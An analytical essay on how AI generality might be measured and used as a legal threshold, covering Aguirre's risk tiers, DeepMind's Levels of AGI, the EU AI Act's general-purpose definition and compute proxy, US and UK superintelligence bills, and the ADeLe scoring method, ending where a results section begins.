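# Measuring the Generality of AI Systems: Task Breadth, Transfer and General Factors as Legal Thresholds

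## What a generality threshold is meant to separate

The generality of an AI system is the range of tasks it can do competently. A chess engine has almost none, because it can only play chess, even though it beats every human player. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude has a good deal, because the same program can translate, write code, draft letters and explain tax rules, though it does some of these much better than others. Engineers call systems like the chess engine narrow, meaning that their developers trained them for one task or a few very similar ones. They call systems like the chatbot general-purpose.

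Some lawmakers and policy writers want stricter rules for general-purpose systems than for narrow ones. The EU AI Act uses "significant generality" in a legal definition, and bills from 2026 use similar wording. Any such rule needs a threshold, and a regulator, an auditor or a company's own evaluators must determine which side of it a system falls on.

That was easier when developers built each system separately. A team that wanted software to find tumours trained a neural network on labelled scans, and the result was a tumour detector. Many teams now start from a foundation model, a model trained on very broad data that people can adapt to many uses. Training it further on a smaller and usually narrower dataset, such as radiology reports, produces a fine-tuned model. Evaluators compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. They also look at training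 compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because anyone with the records can count it.

### The case for treating general systems differently

The proposal in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) depends on a generality threshold. Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to stop companies from building AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything and acts on its own. The essay locates the danger in the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (scope and breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). According to the essay, only humans had all three at a high level in March 2025, and a machine that did could replace people wholesale. A system that lacks one of them is easier to manage. For example, a self-driving car acts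 on its own but only drives, and a capable chatbot that takes no actions relies on its user to act.

The essay argues that breadth matters, apart from skill, because broad systems are harder to predict. Ordinary software and narrow AI often give surprising results, but they rarely do a kind of task that nobody built them to do. A top chess program finds moves that no human would foresee, but it can still only play chess. With general-purpose AI, the kinds of task the system can do may also be a surprise. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it gained abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor predicted. This happened because a huge body of text contains the products of many tasks, and a model has to learn some of those tasks to predict the text well. A regulator can therefore test a narrow system for safety across nearly everything it does, but can't do the same for GPT-4 because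 nobody can list everything it can do.

Aguirre would put the distinction into law partly through liability. Developers of systems high in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they answer for harm whether or not they were at fault, and every company involved in making the system would share that liability. A developer could qualify for a "safe harbour", and return to ordinary fault-based liability, by showing that the system is weak, passive, small in compute, guaranteed controllable, or narrow. Narrow means "having a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" for which the developer specifically designed and trained the system.

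The proposal also sets risk tiers from RT-0 to RT-4, mostly by counting how many of the three properties are strong. Suppose a company plans an agent that will plainly be strong in autonomy and intelligence. If its generality is weak, the agent is in RT-2, and the company must register with a national authority, then submit a safety case and independent audits before deployment. If its generality is strong, the agent is in RT-3, and the company needs the authority's approval before training begins and must later fit a kill switch that nobody can remove. The finding on generality alone therefore decides whether the company needs permission to train the agent. Someone has to make that finding before training, when there is no system to test, and the essay does not explain how.

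Training compute is an imperfect substitute for a measure of generality. Aguirre uses compute as a backstop, with a ban in RT-4 on models above 10^27 FLOP of training compute or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation, but acknowledges that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The compute safe harbour would sit at least ten times below these caps, so at 10^26 FLOP or lower for training. GPT-4, which the essay lists as strongly general, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would fall below a 10^26 training limit. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, used roughly a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's total, so compute does separate the extremes, but it is less reliable for systems in between.

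The remaining option is to judge generality directly. The essay defines strong generality as a wide scope of application, performance of tasks for which nobody deliberately trained the model, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. It counts GPT-4 and MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play several board and video games, as strongly general, but not AlphaFold, autonomous vehicles or image generators. This list is slightly odd, because MuZero plays games while an image generator will draw almost anything a user can describe. It is hard to see which test would rank MuZero as more general unless it gave most of the weight to learning new tasks. The essay does not provide a test, and proposes that consortia of companies, working with NGOs and government agencies, define the terms later.

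It also concedes that narrow systems can be dangerous, and that an expert virology model should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. A generality threshold therefore isn't enough for a safety regime. It can at most identify the systems whose range of uses nobody can bound in advance, leaving dangerous narrow systems to another rule.

### Breadth and skill are different axes

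Definitions of general-purpose AI tend to combine breadth with other properties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), for example, uses a definition with six dimensions. These include a model's size, the variety of its tasks, its training on unlabelled data and its use as a base for other systems, and may also include high performance and market reach. Much of that list is unrelated to how many kinds of task a model can do.

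The best-known attempt to separate breadth from skill is a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI* proposes a grid for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human at most tasks. The rows measure performance, or depth, against people who have the relevant skill: "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Below these is "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Generality, or breadth, has only two columns, narrow and general.

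Stockfish, a chess engine, belongs in the narrow column at the Superhuman level. So does AlphaFold, which does a single task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, better than the world's top scientists. A small chatbot belongs near the bottom of the general column. Morris and colleagues also placed the frontier models of September 2023 there, rating ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as "Emerging AGI" because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but did worse at most other things, including mathematics. That rating is now out of date. By March 2025 Aguirre thought that OpenAI's o3 model, with tools and supporting software, had possibly reached expert level in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences, and frontier models have improved a great deal since.

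But they stayed in the grid's general column as they improved. A law that used only the generality axis would treat a weak chatbot and the best model in the world alike, which is why proposals like Aguirre's also require high capability. Morris and colleagues likewise tied risk to the combination of generality and capability. They expected the risks of narrow systems, at every level of skill, to come mostly from human actions such as misuse, and thought extreme risks were most likely to emerge from general systems in the top two rows.

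The two axes are also less independent than they appear in the drawing. The paper defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so breadth can't be measured until a target is chosen, and raising the target makes the same system narrower.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to having only two columns. They argue that generality comes in degrees and that anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know the degree. Their scale runs from G.0 (no ability in any domain) to G.5 (all human cognitive domains). The levels between are G.1 (one task), G.2 (a family of closely related tasks, such as board games), G.3 (several domains that call on different cognitive abilities) and G.4 (most human cognitive domains). They put AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at G.1 and the 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5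 at G.3. Neither scale has displaced the other. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, prints the two side by side.

Six steps carry more information than two columns, but legislators still have to choose one as the threshold, and the obvious dividing line, between G.2 and G.3, depends on when tasks stop being "closely related". MuZero looks like a G.2 system on this scale, or a little above, but Aguirre counts it as strongly general. AlphaFold's classification is also less settled than it looks. Biologists have adapted protein-structure models to predict how proteins interact, find binding sites for small molecules and design cyclic peptides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines general-purpose systems as those that can perform, "or can be adapted to perform", a wide range of tasks. Under that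 wording, a protein model is arguably general if three or four problems in molecular biology count as a wide range.

### Four decisions and three ways of measuring

Morris and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured their generality axis. They left open which tasks should count, what share of them a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They guessed that the required share would be very high but probably below 100%, but did not name a figure. Anyone who wants to measure breadth directly must make four decisions to fill these gaps.

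The measurer first chooses the domains, which are groups of tasks that each count as one unit. A domain can be an ability such as reasoning, a school subject or an occupation. The measurer then sets the competence bar, the level of performance at which a system counts as able in a domain. An aggregation rule combines the domain results into a single breadth score by averaging them, counting the passes or taking the worst result. The law treats a system as general if its score is above a cutoff.

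The same AI system can count as general or narrow depending on where the bar is set and how the domains are divided. Suppose a chatbot is tested in ten domains, four of which concern language, and a system counts as general if it passes at least half. The chatbot beats the median skilled adult in six domains, including all four language ones, and beats 90% of skilled adults in two. If the bar is the median, it passes six of ten and is general. If the bar is the 90th percentile, it passes two and is narrow. The four language domains could also reasonably be merged into one, because they test much the same thing. The chatbot would then pass only three of seven at the median, making it narrow.

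One response is to report a profile instead of a single number. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the 2023 grid, proposes testing systems on ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and reporting how each system compares with a sample of adults on each faculty. For researchers, a profile is clearly better than an average because it preserves the weak spots that an average hides. But a regulator enforcing a yes-or-no rule would still need a way to combine the scores and a cutoff to turn the profile into a verdict.

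*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival ways of settling claims about AGI, credits the 2023 grid with making generality an explicit axis. It also finds that the grid needs to specify further how human percentiles translate into levels, that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or the benchmarks, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. That tie matters little for a research vocabulary, but in a law it would give a company influence over a threshold that its own products have to stay under.

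Breadth measures take the most direct approach, counting the domains in which a system is competent. Two other families of measures assess generality in different ways.

Transfer measures test whether training or experience on one kind of task improves performance on another. The evaluator keeps a whole kind of task, called a held-out task family, out of the system's training and measures how well the system performs on it. Without such a test, a long list of passes might only show that a developer trained the system for everything on the list. Similarly, Morris and colleagues called the ability to learn new skills essential to generality because no developer can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. Two of the three clauses in Aguirre's definition of strong generality, those about untrained tasks and new learning, concern transfer.

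General-factor measures come from the study of human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers can run the same analysis on a population of AI models and score each model on the resulting dimension. This appears to avoid weighting domains arbitrarily, because the weights come from the data. But the dimension may be unrelated to breadth, and Aguirre warns that the correlations between abilities are imperfect even in humans and may be quite different in AI.

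### Two difficulties for any measure

Foundation models are broad by default. Predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training on this one task produces a general system, and Aguirre rightly rejects the claim that language models are narrow because they train only to predict the next word. A breadth test may therefore classify almost any chatbot built on such a model as general, even a modest one. A threshold that covers nearly every language model on the market mostly separates language models from everything else, which a regulator could do without measuring anything.

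Specialised models made from foundation models also keep much of the foundation model's general knowledge. Aguirre expects developers working under a compute limit to use perhaps half of it on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks, which would produce models with superhuman specialist skill and near-human general intelligence. The essay's rules leave it unclear how such a model would be treated. Its compute accounting counts all the compute used to make the original model towards a fine-tuned model's total, and the compute of the larger model towards the total of a distilled model, which learns from the larger model's outputs. But the safe harbour for narrow systems depends on what the developer designed and trained the model to do, and on that basis the developer has a fair case for calling it narrow.

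Even self-driving cars, the standard example of a narrow system, can have this problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names them as narrow and leaves them out of its scope. But Aguirre points out that driving safely enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of how the world works. A carmaker that gets this knowledge by starting from a foundation model will be selling a narrow product with a general model inside it.

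## What existing laws and bills ask the measurer to decide

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. This definition largely determines whether a specialised product with a general model inside it counts as general in the European Union. It applies regardless of how the company puts the model on the market, but models that the company uses only for research, development or prototyping before a launch are exempt.

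Companies that supply such models must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies could be fined for breaking these rules from August 2026. The duties are mostly paperwork, so a wrong verdict has much milder consequences in the EU than it would under two bills from September 2026, one American and one British, that include prison among their penalties.

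### The wording of the EU definition

The definition touches on three of the measurer's four decisions and settles none of them. "Distinct" bears on the choice of domains because it requires different tasks, not variations on one, but the article has no test for when two tasks differ. "Competently" requires a competence bar but doesn't specify which people or models to compare with. The only cutoffs are the words "wide" and "significant". The definition has no aggregation rule, so a model that is excellent at twenty tasks and very bad at twenty others might or might not meet it.

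It is also unclear whether "significant generality" adds anything to "a wide range of distinct tasks". If generality is just the range of tasks a system can do, the two phrases mean the same thing. A court might prefer a reading that gives each phrase its own meaning. Generality would then have to mean more than range, perhaps including an ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks, which the measurer would need a transfer test to assess.

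The article also mentions models trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of raw data, such as the next word, without labels written by people. The words "including where" introduce this phrase as an example, so a model trained in another way can still qualify.

The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles, use different criteria for generality. Recital 97 bases the definition on what a model can do, especially its generality and its competence across tasks. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example because they produce text, audio, images or video flexibly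 enough to suit many tasks.

### Four ways to identify distinct tasks

The problem with "distinct tasks" was visible while the Act was still a draft. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examined the definition that EU governments had agreed in December 2022, which covered systems whose providers intended them for "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation and question answering. They thought it was loose enough to include linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. In a survey they cite, 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose and another 13% weren't sure.

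The most concrete of the rival definitions they reviewed came from Moës, writing for The Future Society, a think tank. Moës wanted to define a general-purpose system as one that scores above x% on an official EU test suite for generality, but did not specify x. As a stopgap, Moës suggested that the EU keep a list of tasks and count a system as general-purpose if it could foreseeably do a broad range of them, for example ten or more, without substantial modification.

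Uuk and colleagues examined four approaches, the first of which is to count the tasks a system could in principle do. This requires a list of tasks, and existing lists vary greatly in length. O*NET, a US database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements and also groups work into about 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. O*NET's longer list separates "recommending" economic policies from "advising" on them, although one ability covers both. Officials would have to merge such duplicates and keep adding new tasks, and they should expect developers to aim just below the number the law sets.

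A count of tasks also includes those a system does badly. A crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but the result would be useless. The second approach therefore uses benchmarks to measure performance. Uuk and colleagues thought setting a satisfactory level would be difficult but achievable. They warned that benchmarks can measure the wrong thing and that developers may misrepresent what their systems can do. Companies usually benefit from doing well on a test, but a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits from failing this one.

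The third approach is adaptability, meaning how easily a system takes on a new task after a few examples or some further training. A face-recognition system is useless without a picture of a face. By contrast, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on the language model GPT-3, found prompts that gave them access to all of GPT-3's capabilities. An adaptability test can find a broad model behind a narrow product, which a list of the product's advertised functions would miss. But some systems without a fixed purpose do not adapt in this way, so failing the test doesn't prove that a system is narrow.

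The last approach is emergence, in which new abilities appear when developers train larger models. By late 2022 researchers had listed more than 100 such abilities in language models, including causal judgment and a modified form of arithmetic. Uuk and colleagues considered observed emergence good evidence of generality, but they considered emergence a poor legal test because nobody could reliably predict which systems would show it, most of the evidence came from language models, and not observing it proved little.

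They recommended treating a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four, although they also wanted regulators to consider all four together. They did not propose thresholds or test the procedure on real systems. An any-of-four rule is harder to evade, since a developer has to stay below every threshold, but one loose test can make the whole rule too broad. A loose adaptability test, for example, would cover practically every large language model. The definition in the final Act includes the first two ideas, a range of tasks and competent performance, and drops the provider's intentions.

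### A proxy based on compute and output

The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, concluded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that models and their uses vary too much for a precise list of capabilities and tasks to be feasible. It instead uses an "indicative criterion", under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text, code or speech), images from text, or video from text.

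Compute is convenient because companies can estimate it fairly easily and it combines the number of parameters with the amount of training data. The usual approximation for language models is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with a billion parameters, the size in recital 98, therefore reaches the threshold of 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. If its developer stops at 2 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the threshold. But 2 trillion tokens is about as much text as twenty million books contain, which is surely a large amount of data, so the model should still count as general under recital 98.

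The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation. Its earlier reference list had included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, but officials decided that these models, which academic groups and non-profits had made for research, were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The threshold therefore reflects how much compute developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model, rather than tests of how many tasks models can do.

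The second half of the criterion is closer to a judgment about breadth. The European Commission reasons that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video generators are usually narrower, but they may also qualify because they can produce such varied content. The EU criterion reverses two of Aguirre's classifications. An image generator trained with enough compute meets it, while MuZero fails it because it produces none of the listed outputs.

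Officials acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy and may use benchmarks in future. The guidelines are not binding on companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The guidelines also allow that, "exceptionally", a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and that a model that misses the criterion is general-purpose if it has both qualities. Disputed cases therefore depend on the wording of Article 3(63).

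### What the worked examples exclude

The guidelines apply the criterion to ten imaginary models, one in scope and nine out of it.

| What the model does | Training compute (FLOP) | Does it meet the proxy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely general-purpose |
| Generates text but has no wide range of abilities | 10^22 | No, too little compute | Not general-purpose |
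| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | Not general-purpose if narrow |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | Not general-purpose if narrow |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes | Not general-purpose if narrow |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | 10^24 | Yes | Not general-purpose if narrow |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No, wrong output | Not general-purpose if narrow |
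| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No, wrong output | Not general-purpose if narrow |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, sung lyrics count as speech | Not general-purpose if narrow |
| Generates sound effects | 10^24 | Yes, it can produce poor speech | Not general-purpose if narrow |

Six of the nine excluded models meet the proxy, with ten times the compute it requires, and are excluded only because of the exception. The reasoning is nearly the same each time: a model that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks is not really general-purpose. The guidelines give no method for determining whether a model is limited in this way.

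A program that only turns speech into text obviously does one task, so nobody needs to judge its breadth. If the developer adds translation between forty languages, speaker identification and meeting summaries, the program could count as doing four distinct tasks or a single task called speech processing. The amount of compute doesn't determine which count is right, so the company still has to make the breadth judgment that the compute proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

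The music example shows that a model's apparent range depends heavily on how its outputs are divided into tasks. The European Commission treats a music model that produces a string quartet, an advertising jingle and a lullaby as doing one task three times, but it credits image models, which can produce portraits, logos and wiring diagrams, with a wide range of distinct tasks. There may be a good reason for the difference, since people use pictures in more kinds of work than they use songs, but the Commission doesn't give one in its guidelines.

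The image-sharpening example doesn't quite fit the criterion's wording, which refers to text-to-image generation, because a model that sharpens photographs takes a photograph as input. The guidelines still treat it as meeting the criterion, simply because it generates images, and then exclude it as narrow. They describe the sound-effects model's speech as poor because its content may not stay consistent over a short conversation, which is the closest these examples come to setting a minimum standard of competence.

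The output test mostly decides the chess and weather cases, and narrowness only confirms the result. Models that are broad but produce no language, images or video are harder to classify. An adapted protein model, for example, would not meet the proxy and could qualify only through the other exception, which again depends on what counts as a wide range.

The proxy is still useful for ordinary cases. The developers of a large chatbot and a small spam filter can both tell, without testing anything, that the Act covers the chatbot and not the filter. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission reasonably describes the 10^23 criterion as "not an absolute rule", but the exceptions are where companies are likely to disagree with the regulator.

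### The US bill: matching humans across a broad range

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and this second definition has no breadth requirement.

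The word "match" in the summary makes the ban much wider than its name suggests, because it would also ban AGI, which researchers usually place one step below superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Senator Bernie Sanders' office published three weeks earlier, referred instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) also gave the test as exceeding human cognitive ability.

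The summary also does not specify which humans the system has to match. If the standard is a typical adult, the best chatbots of 2026 probably meet it already, since they do better than most people at programming, translation, mathematics and exam questions in many subjects. If it is the leading expert in each field, far fewer systems qualify. The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous, because law is one domain containing thousands of tasks. A specialised legal model could match people on a broad range of tasks within that one domain. A prosecutor could then argue from the phrase that the model is superintelligent, while its developer could use the same phrase to argue that it is narrow.

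The modification clause requires the measurer to consider systems that do not exist yet. A model might fail the breadth test when it is sold, then pass after a customer fine-tunes it for a week or gives it better tools. Whether that modification is easy depends on the customer's skill, budget and access to the model, and the summary sets no limit on any of these.

Critics have concentrated on a different part of the bill. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because the introduced text also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The term covers characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the six the bill lists include hacking and the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors stated in their press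 release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. One characteristic is enough for the ban to apply, so by the sponsors' description it would cover current frontier models.

This is a strong objection, because it relies only on the sponsors' own estimate of what the models can do. It also means that a prosecutor might rarely need the breadth clause. At the launch, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. That is compatible with Schlangen's reading, which concerns only the frontier models. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" confined to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but Reason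 found that it mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the September bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

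### The UK bill: power over the state, and skills that transfer

The British bill leaves breadth out of its definition. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to Parliament on 8 September 2026. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support this one, though it was considering narrower measures on national security risks.

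ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition in the bill that Sobel introduced, which is almost word for word the same.

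This definition might include a program that could only disable military and police networks, and might exclude a chatbot with expert knowledge of every academic subject. The measurer does not have to divide competence into domains or count them, but must instead judge who would win a conflict between an AI system and the British state. That is at least as hard, because no laboratory can stage such a conflict.

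The draft therefore relies heavily on warning signs that evaluators can test. It names four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions to stop developers from materially improving any of these skills. An improvement is "material" if a qualified evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. Regulations could set test thresholds as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement.

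Section 13(4)(c) of ControlAI's draft also concerns breadth. It requires the precautions to cover other capabilities that are "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in a precursor skill because they share techniques, knowledge or underlying competencies with it. Suppose a company trains a model to find and repair bugs in ordinary software. Finding a bug is also the first step in exploiting one, so the training may make the model better at cyberattacks even if the company removed every example of hacking from the data. The company would have to identify and manage that effect.

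To apply the clause, an evaluator would need to test transfer by comparing the model with a similar one that had not had the training. Bug repair is an easy case because the connection is obvious. But general reasoning, planning and programming might each raise all four precursor skills, and developers of foundation models constantly work on these. A broad reading of the clause would therefore cover most of what makes a model generally useful.

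The draft has a partial safeguard against that reading. Before making the regulations, the minister must give Parliament evidence that the precautions don't restrict more than the identified threats require, and must review this assessment at least every six months. The minister would therefore need measurements of how much a gain in one skill raises another, repeated as models change.

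## One complete scoring procedure, from test questions to verdict

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published attempt to measure generality for the EU AI Act. It turns Article 3(63) into a test that starts with exam-style questions and ends with a yes or no. The four academics who wrote it worked as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), their work informed the Commission's guidelines, although officials chose the compute proxy over this test.

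Burden and colleagues wanted a procedure that is easy to apply, hard to manipulate and useful for about two years. The evaluator first defines exactly what is being tested and rejects any model that can't take instructions for varied tasks. The evaluator then scores each remaining model in four domains, combines its scores and compares the result with a cutoff.

### Defining and screening the model

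A language model with no software around it is an "inert matrix", as Burden and colleagues put it, because nobody can give it instructions. Every test therefore examines a model together with its setup, and the setup affects the score. A calculator makes arithmetic trivial, and web search supplies facts that the model never learned. Evaluators should fix the list of tools in advance and give every model the same ones, but Burden and colleagues leave the choice of tools to policymakers. That choice could change a verdict, since a calculator helps with quantitative reasoning, which is part of one of the four domains.

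Next, the evaluator excludes models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, speech or a few worked examples. This step would remove a chess engine or a weather model, two of the Commission's examples, before any scoring. It works less well for a music generator, which follows many kinds of written instructions but responds only with music.

Evaluators test each model that passes the screening in its own medium, so a speech model would get spoken questions and give spoken answers. A model that works in several media needs to be competent in only one of them. But the question set that Burden and colleagues recommend exists only in text, so an evaluator who wanted to score an image generator would have to write a new one.

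### Four domains from a list of 14

The list of abilities comes from earlier research on AI in the workplace. It draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy with a general factor at the top. Testing all 14 would be a burden on developers, so Burden and colleagues keep four:

- **Attention and search:** finding the items that matter in a stream of information.
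- **Comprehension and expression:** understanding language and putting ideas into words.
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples and learning from instructions.
- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** working with numbers and drawing conclusions from premises.

The procedure scores comprehension and expression separately, and does the same for quantitative and logical reasoning, so four domains produce six scores. It drops the other ten of the 14 domains: planning, memory, vision, hearing, physical movement, navigation, communication, emotional control, understanding other minds and judging one's own confidence. Burden and colleagues accept that other selections may be defensible. Factual knowledge is not among the 14, and its absence has a large effect on the results.

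### Rating what each question demands

Burden and colleagues score a domain with Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a method that rates the questions before it scores the model. They reject simply counting correct answers on a relevant benchmark because benchmarks differ in difficulty, and 70% on a hard one may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

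The ADeLe set has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, including law school admission tests, olympiad mathematics and medical calculations. Each question has 18 ratings, from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high). Eleven ratings cover thinking skills, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. That makes 289,944 ratings, too many to do by hand, so Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the questions using written rubrics. Five members of their team also rated a sample of 900, with three people on each, and settled their differences. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

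Besides serving as the rater, GPT-4o was one of the models under test and one of the two models that graded the answers, which isn't ideal. Its use as the rater looks like a minor problem, because when Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 instead for the journal version of the paper, the ratings predicted models' successes almost as well.

Most questions demand several things at once, which makes failures hard to interpret. One medical question about a 58-year-old man needs level 3 logical reasoning but level 5 knowledge of applied science. A model that gets it wrong may reason well enough but know too little medicine. When scoring one demand, ADeLe therefore excludes any question with a higher level on another, so this question doesn't count towards the level 3 result for logical reasoning.

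Questions with tied ratings are kept. A mathematics problem rated 4 for each of logic, quantity and abstraction counts towards all three scores, so the domain scores are less independent than you would expect from their separate names.

### Reading an ability score off a curve

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the scoring with Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and its knowledge of natural science. Natural science isn't one of the four domains, but the evaluator reads every score the same way.

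After setting questions aside, 3,785 of the 16,108 remain. The evaluator sorts them by their natural-science rating and plots the share that Llama answered correctly at each level. Levels 0 and 1 have no points because no question survives there. At level 5, which has 699 questions, Llama got fewer than 40% right. The evaluator then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the points:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(x − a)))

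Here x is the demand level, P(x) is the chance of a correct answer, s is how steeply the curve falls, and a is the level at which the chance is one half. The ability score is the area under the curve from zero upwards, which equals (1/s) ln(1 + e^(sa)). This is almost the same as a for a capable model, but it can't be negative for a very weak one. Llama's curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, so its ability score is 4.3.

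The method has two advantages for a legal test. First, the ability score doesn't depend on how many questions each level has. If someone added 500 copies of every level 5 question, Llama's overall share of correct answers would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability score, would stay the same. Second, the score depends only on the model's own answers, so a company's result wouldn't change because a competitor released a better model.

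The procedure also has weaknesses. The curve is fitted partly to an invented point, which assumes that every model scores zero at level 20 and carries half of the total weight. A score above 5 comes from extending the curve past the hardest level in the set. The expression score also rests on little evidence, because Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, which automatic graders handle badly, and few of the remaining questions demand much writing skill.

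An ability score of 4 also means that the model fails about half of the level 4 questions. A distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and abilities near that level solved 61.8% of an easier set of olympiad problems and 13.3% of a harder one. Whether the model counts as competent at olympiad mathematics depends on which set the evaluator uses.

Burden and colleagues defend the scores partly by arguing that ADeLe ratings predict which new questions a model will get right. They claim that the method "routinely" reaches an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5. "Routinely" is a bit generous, since only five of the 15 models in the 2025 results reach 0.85, and the weighted average is 0.84. The average drops to 0.75 on benchmarks that were not used to train the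 predictor, though the best rival method reaches only 0.69 on them. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, but this is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 mislabeled as accuracy.

### Results for 15 models

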